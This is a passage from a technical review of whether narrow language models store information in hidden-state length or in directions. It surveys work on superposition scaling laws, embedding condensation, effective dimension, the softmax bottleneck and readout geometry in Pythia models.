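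LayerNorm and RMSNorm both ignore the input's overall length, so the difference would have to come mainly from the mean, which only LayerNorm subtracts. Gupta and colleagues show that subtracting the mean removes the part of the hidden state along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In most of their models there was almost nothing to remove. Hidden states were on average 89.9 degrees from that direction in Pythia-1.4B and 90.0 degrees in Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm. GPT-2 XL was an exception, at 101 degrees. These measurements make it unlikely that subtracting the mean explains the reversal, although nobody has tested this by training two models that differ only in their normalisation layers.

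Alternatively, TinyLlama may have shorter hidden states, so the same displacement would disturb them more. In three models with a width of 4096, Gupta and colleagues measured average norms of 44 in Llama-2-7B and 12 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 216 in Pythia-6.9B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) also reports norms at least 4.8 times larger in Pythia than in Llama at every layer compared. Neither study covers TinyLlama.

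Short hidden states would explain a lower ratio, but probably not a reversal. In Pythia-410M, the ratio was still 1.4 at a displacement of 20, which is about the full length of a typical hidden state. If TinyLlama's norms were below 2, a displacement of 2 could flip some hidden states instead of shortening them, which would do great harm. But matching that displacement would take a rotation of more than 60 degrees at every disturbed layer, which should also do great harm. Rescaling could be five times as harmful only if rotation did fairly little damage. The paper reports only the ratio for TinyLlama, not the two losses needed to check this.

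## How narrow and wide language models use their directions

Disturbing a hidden state shows how sensitive a model is to errors in length and direction, but not how training makes use of a limited number of dimensions. The argument for encoding by scale depends on the assumption that training moves some information into length. Training could instead keep the information in directions, with the narrow model making more errors as a result. In that case, narrow models should have more overlap between directions than wide ones, and their predictions should be worse by about as much as the extra overlap would cause.

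### Overlap and loss at different widths

Liu, Liu and Gore provide the best evidence for this alternative, although they set out to explain why loss falls so regularly as language models grow. The part of the loss that depends on model size falls by about the same factor with every doubling in size, and they suspected that interference between feature vectors was responsible.

The toy networks could store features in two ways. In weak superposition, only the most common features have vectors, about one per dimension. In strong superposition, every feature has a vector and the vectors overlap. Ordinary weight decay led to weak superposition, and the modified training that pushes the vectors towards length 1 led to strong superposition.

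Extra width helps the two kinds of network by different amounts. In weak superposition, the error comes from the features the network ignores, so it depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−1.2, then in a network of width d, the combined frequency of all features after the d-th is roughly proportional to d^−0.2. Doubling the width therefore removes only about 13% of the error.

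In strong superposition, the error comes from squared overlaps. These average about 1/d, so doubling the width halves the error.

The largest toy networks had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (their width). The researchers tried three patterns of feature frequency and fitted the error as a constant divided by a power of the width. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the width halves the error. In strong superposition, the exponents for the three patterns were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. In weak superposition, the error was higher than in strong superposition and followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

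If a few features are far more common than the rest, the exponent in strong superposition can rise above 1, because the error then comes mostly from rare features with large overlaps. Word frequencies in natural language aren't that uneven, so the theory predicts an exponent near 1 for language models.

To test this, the researchers examined open models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its vector in the output matrix as the feature vector. Every token's vector had non-zero length, so by their definition all the models were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. The data were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a curve to them.

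They did fit the loss, which they measured on four collections of text, with the formula

L = C / dᵃ + L₀

The constant C and the exponent a were the same for all models, but L₀, the part of the loss that width does not affect, could differ for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, another model family, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, halving the width multiplies the width-dependent part of the loss by about 1.9.

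### What the fit can and can't establish

The theory connects overlaps to loss through the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities. Suppose two wrong tokens should both have a score of 0, but interference changes their scores to 0.1 and −0.1. Their exponentials then add up to 2.010 instead of 2. The errors nearly cancel, but the small excess takes probability away from the right token. If the errors double to 0.2 and −0.2, the sum is 2.040, so the excess is four times as large. The excess therefore depends on the squared overlap, which is proportional to 1/d.

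This derivation assumes that the final hidden state has length 1 after normalisation. The usual normalisation layers give it a length of √d before the scale vector multiplies it. Unless the scale vector then shrinks it, interference changes the scores by much more than 0.1, and the approximation is poor.

We would expect this fit if narrow models had more interference. If they used length to avoid most of it, their loss should rise more slowly than the squared overlaps as the width falls. Assuming that interference causes the loss, an exponent of 0.91 means that narrow models can compensate only a little this way.

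That assumption is hard to check, because wider models also have more layers and more parameters. In the models that Liu, Liu and Gore examined, the parameter count grew roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so a power law in one of these quantities will look like a power law in the others. The researchers accept that some of the loss must come from limited depth, but they can't separate the effect of depth from that of width. They also cite an older theory that predicts the same 1/d for a different reason, which is that a wider network averages out noise across more units that compute the same thing.

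The overlaps are weak evidence about what training does, since random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. They also cover only the token vectors in the output matrix, and a model could store other features differently in its middle layers. The toy network results can't rule out an onion representation either, because those networks read all the features at once and can't subtract one item before reading the next.

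### Hidden states that point the same way

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* that, in small models, the hidden states of different tokens in a text often come to point in nearly the same direction as they pass through the layers. They call this *embedding condensation*. If small models were short of directions, we might expect nearly the opposite, with hidden states spread over all the available directions.

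To measure how the models use their directions, the researchers gave each model 100 passages from Wikipedia and computed the cosine between the hidden states of every pair of tokens in a passage at each layer. In GPT-2 Small, the cosines rose with depth until almost all of them were close to 1. Qwen3-0.6B showed the same tendency less strongly. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, the cosines either stayed moderate or rose at first and then gradually fell.

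To compare many models, the researchers averaged the cosines at each layer and calculated the rank correlation between this average and the layer number. The correlation depends on how steadily the average cosine rises, not on how high it gets. For example, average cosines of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in successive layers give a correlation of 1, the maximum, which counts as the most severe condensation. Averages of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 give −1, although those hidden states are much more closely aligned. The researchers also looked at the average cosine in the last few layers, where small models again had higher values but the trend was weaker.

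They then trained four models similar to GPT-2 on a billion tokens each to isolate the effect of size. The larger models again condensed less. But the four differed only in the size of the perceptron's inner layer, so they all had the same number of hidden dimensions in which to keep directions apart. The experiment shows that adding parameters can reduce condensation, but it doesn't show whether hidden dimension has an effect. GPT-2 Small and XL do differ in hidden dimension (768 and 1600), but also in depth and number of parameters.

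Models also don't seem to learn condensation. In checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, the correlation was strongly positive before training began and became negative as training went on. Mathematicians have proved that the hidden states in an idealised transformer gather at a single point as the number of layers goes to infinity, which gives this some theoretical support. If small models follow the same course as Olmo, they are condensed because training has failed to undo their initial condensation, not because it saves space.

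### Distillation and the dispersion loss

Distillation trains a small model to match a larger model's outputs. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and found that the distilled versions condensed about as much as the ordinary ones. They point out that distillation does not directly constrain the small model's intermediate hidden states.

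They therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises hidden states for pointing the same way:

log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / (πτ))

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the hidden states of tokens i and j, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all pairs of different tokens. A pair that points in the same direction adds 1 to the sum, and a pair at right angles adds only exp(−1/(2τ)). Training can reduce this *dispersion loss* only by changing angles, because the loss doesn't depend on the hidden states' lengths. The researchers also designed a version that pushes hidden states apart by distance. A model could reduce that version just by lengthening its hidden states, so they added a penalty on length.

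When the researchers used the dispersion loss throughout training, the average score on ten tests of language understanding rose by 1.17 points, or 3.3% of the baseline score. In their lay summary for the ICML conference, they describe the improvement as modest.

The model did modestly better when an extra training term spread out its directions, even though its hidden dimension stayed the same. This suggests that ordinary training had left some useful directions unused. If so, the argument for encoding by scale is weaker, because the model could use those directions instead of length to hold more information. The gain could have another cause, though, since many extra penalties improve a model slightly by reducing overfitting.

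### A shared vector can raise every cosine

Condensed hidden states can still differ in ways that later components can read because, like storage vectors, they may share a large vector. For example, the hidden states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, which would count as almost complete condensation, but it is that high only because both contain the vector (10, 0, 0). A later component can easily distinguish them by computing the dot product with (0, 1, −1), which is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

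More generally, suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector m and a part of length s that belongs to the token, and that all these parts are perpendicular to m and to one another. The cosine between any two hidden states is then

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

If the shared vector is three times as long as the tokens' own parts, the cosine is 0.9, and if it is ten times as long, 0.99. The tokens' own parts are at right angles in both cases.

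A shared vector needn't interfere with later computation. In the output step, it adds nearly the same amount to a given token's score in every text, as a learned constant would. The amount varies slightly because normalisation divides by a slightly different number each time. But the shared vector takes up much of the length that normalisation allows. In the first example, the tokens' own parts are about a tenth as long after normalisation as they would be without it. Later components can compensate with larger weights, unless noise has already obscured the differences between those parts.

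We could distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one by subtracting the average hidden state before computing the cosines. The tokens would still have their own directions if the cosines fell to near 0, but most of the differences between tokens would be gone if the cosines stayed near 1. The measure of embedding condensation does not include this subtraction.

### Effective dimension

A cosine compares two hidden states at a time. To see how many dimensions a whole set of hidden states occupies, researchers use an *effective dimension*, which counts directions according to how much the hidden states vary along them. One common version is the participation ratio. It takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the hidden states along their main axes and computes

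(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the hidden states vary equally along five axes and not at all along the others, the result is 5. If they vary along only two axes, with variances of 9 and 1, the result is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one axis.

In August 2026, Guda, in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), used this measure to ask whether wider models use more dimensions for their output. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda divided each hidden state into parts:

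1. the part along the output vector of the token that the model predicts;
2. the part in the few directions along which the remaining hidden states differ most between prompts;
3. the part in the directions that come next by the same measure;
4. everything else.

Guda calls the first three parts together the prediction interface. The table gives the effective dimension of the second, third and fourth parts for three pairs of models, each pair from one family. The prompts were 14 questions with one-token answers, and each question was worded in 16 ways.

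| Model | Width | Second part | Third part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 42.5 |

The interface stays narrow as the models get wider, and so do the other parts. Llama 70B is twice as wide as Llama 8B but has no more effective dimensions in any part. Guda concludes that extra width adds room without adding active dimensions. The type of prompt had a much larger influence than width. The effective dimension of the second part averaged 13.6 over the ten instruction-tuned models when they continued the openings of stories, compared with about 4 for the one-token answers.

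Guda chose the second and third parts by how much they vary between prompts, not by their effect on the output, so the name "prediction interface" may be stronger than the method justifies. Interventions provide better support for the name. Disturbing the second part changed the output immediately, while disturbing the third changed it several tokens later. The fourth part also mattered, although it is only weakly aligned with the output step.

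The choice of prompts also limits what we can conclude about capacity. A set of 224 hidden states can't vary along more than 223 axes, however wide the model is. With only 14 different questions, most of the variation will lie along far fewer. Testing whether a wide model can use thousands of dimensions would require thousands of varied texts.

Even with enough texts, a low participation ratio doesn't mean that the other dimensions are unused. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.1 along each of 1,000 others. The participation ratio is about 4, although the model may be using all 1,001 axes. Rare features would produce this pattern, since a feature that is almost never active adds almost nothing to the variance. We therefore can't conclude from an effective dimension of 40 that a model of width 1024 has many unused dimensions.

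None of the models in the study is narrow, either. Guda cites one study that includes narrower models, a 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues of OPT models with widths from 1024 to 4096. They used a different measure, based on distances between neighbouring hidden states, and got values of around 10, which again hardly changed with width.

### The softmax bottleneck

Long before these measurements, researchers knew that a small width must restrict a language model's output step. Each token's score is a dot product with the final hidden state, so a table of scores with a row for every text and a column for every token can't have a rank (the number of linearly independent rows) higher than the width d. The true probabilities of language may need a table of higher rank. This restriction is called the *softmax bottleneck*, after the function that turns scores into probabilities.

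A model of width 2 with four tokens might have the output vectors (1, 0) for "east", (−1, 0) for "west", (0, 1) for "north" and (0, −1) for "south". In some texts, such as a sentence about where the sun rises or sets, "east" and "west" are the two most likely words. No hidden state in this model can give them the two highest scores, because the scores of "east" and "west" always add up to 0, and so do those of "north" and "south". If "east" scores 3, for example, then "west" scores −3, while at least one of "north" and "south" scores 0 or more.

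A norm code can't get around this restriction, because making the hidden state longer multiplies all four scores by the same number. A third dimension would solve the problem, since "east" and "west" could then share a component that the other two lack.

In 2024, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot proposed the softmax bottleneck as a reason for saturation, in which the performance of some small models stops improving or even declines late in training. They linked saturation to the low rank of the output step, and reported that models with a width below about 1,000 tended to develop degenerate hidden states at that stage.

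Later work has made the link less certain. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) covers models trained with many different settings. The effective rank of the output matrix, a measure similar to effective dimension, tended to be higher in models that performed better. But a high effective rank did not guarantee good performance, and it depended on training choices such as the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. The effective rank of the final hidden states hardly changed with these choices and correlated only weakly with that of the output matrix. A low effective rank in the output matrix may therefore accompany poor performance without causing it.

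Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the effective rank of hidden states in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion. Effective rank went through three phases during training rather than steadily rising or falling. Two fully trained models could therefore be in different phases, and the resulting difference in effective rank could be mistaken for an effect of width.

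### Late layers in narrow Pythia models

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, ICML 2026) found a difference between narrow and wide models in a similar range of widths. Xu tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The test compares how well the distances between hidden states at a given layer match the readout subspace, a set of directions that the output matrix uses, and how well they match same-sized random sets of directions.

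At their best layers, all the models matched the readout subspace 9 to 24 standard deviations better than chance. Models with a width of 2048 or more kept this match in their late layers during training, but those with a width of up to 1024 gradually lost it, even while their loss was still improving.

Xu traced the loss of the match to a few dominant directions. The hidden states of narrow models vary a great deal along these directions, which turn away from the readout subspace during training. Removing these directions restored the match, so the structure related to prediction was still present.

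For example, suppose the second entry of a hidden state decides the next token and the first entry has no effect on it. The hidden states (50, 1) and (−50, 1) lead to the same prediction but are 100 apart, while (50, 1) and (50, −1) lead to different predictions and are only 2 apart. We can't infer anything about the predictions from these distances until we remove the first entry. But a dot product with (0, 1) picks out the second entry even when the first is still there, which would explain why the loss could keep improving.

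This fits the alternative to encoding by scale fairly well. The narrow models still had the information in directions, but the dominant directions obscured it in the distances. Xu describes the change as a trade-off forced by limited capacity, but the abstract does not identify what the dominant directions encode. They could hold useful information that a wide model would store elsewhere, or they could be a by-product of training, such as massive activations.

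The evidence for a threshold between widths 1024 and 2048 is also weak, because the wider Pythia models also have more parameters. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have different ratios of rotation damage to rescaling damage, are on opposite sides of this gap, so the two differences may be related, but no experiment has shown that they are.

### Small changes that matter to the output

In the May 2026 version of the preprint, Xu made the same claim about width as in the conference paper. In November, Xu replaced that version with a paper on another question, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), whose main text does not claim a difference between narrow and wide models.

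In the new paper, Xu studied directions in the final hidden state that the output matrix amplifies very little. Xu sorted all the directions by how much a step along each one changes the tokens' scores, and took the bottom 5%. For each of 1,024 web texts, Xu replaced the hidden state's component in those directions with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu also made random changes of the same length.

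As expected, the changes in the bottom 5% of directions moved the scores less than the random changes did. But on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much in all ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. The bottom directions had the larger effect on the prediction in only 47% to 68% of the texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

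A prediction depends mainly on the differences between a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely, so a slight rise in one score and a slight fall in the other can change the prediction. The same changes to the scores of two absurd continuations would not affect it, yet a distance measured over the whole vocabulary is the same in both cases. Xu found that a large share of the difference between the two leading tokens lies in the directions that the output matrix amplifies least.

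This weakens the earlier width result as evidence of lost information, because that test relied on distances between hidden states. If small distances can determine a prediction, a narrow model's hidden states could be well organised for prediction and still fail the test.

Xu's results also cast doubt on the argument that GPT-2 Small has room to spare because it gives up some dimensions to its confidence neurons. Xu did not test GPT-2, but the models in the study used the directions with the smallest effect on the scores to choose between likely tokens. Removing those directions from the output matrix raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. So a direction isn't necessarily spare just because the output matrix barely amplifies it.

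### Norms at different widths

None of these studies measures how much information the norm of a hidden state carries at different widths. Guda reports that direction, not magnitude, drives the behaviour of all 18 models, the smallest of which has 7 billion parameters. The norm-only probes on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and the disturbance ratios for the two Pythia models come closest to comparing widths.

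Liu, Liu and Gore measured the lengths of the token vectors in the output matrix across model sizes. The average length hardly changed with size in any of the four families. These vectors are weights, which stay the same for every text, so their lengths can't show whether a hidden state's length carries information. But the measurements give no evidence that small models make up for crowded directions by spreading their token vectors over a wider range of lengths.

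The same paper discusses an architecture, nGPT, that could directly test whether narrow models rely on the norm more than wide ones. In nGPT, every hidden state has a length of 1, so a norm code is impossible, although an onion code could survive in the ratios between items. Liu, Liu and Gore cite published results in which nGPT trains faster and performs better than an ordinary transformer, and they think this is because fixing the lengths encourages superposition. A researcher could train both architectures at several widths, from a few hundred dimensions upwards. If narrow models do rely more on the norm, fixing the length should help them less than it helps wide models, or even make them worse.
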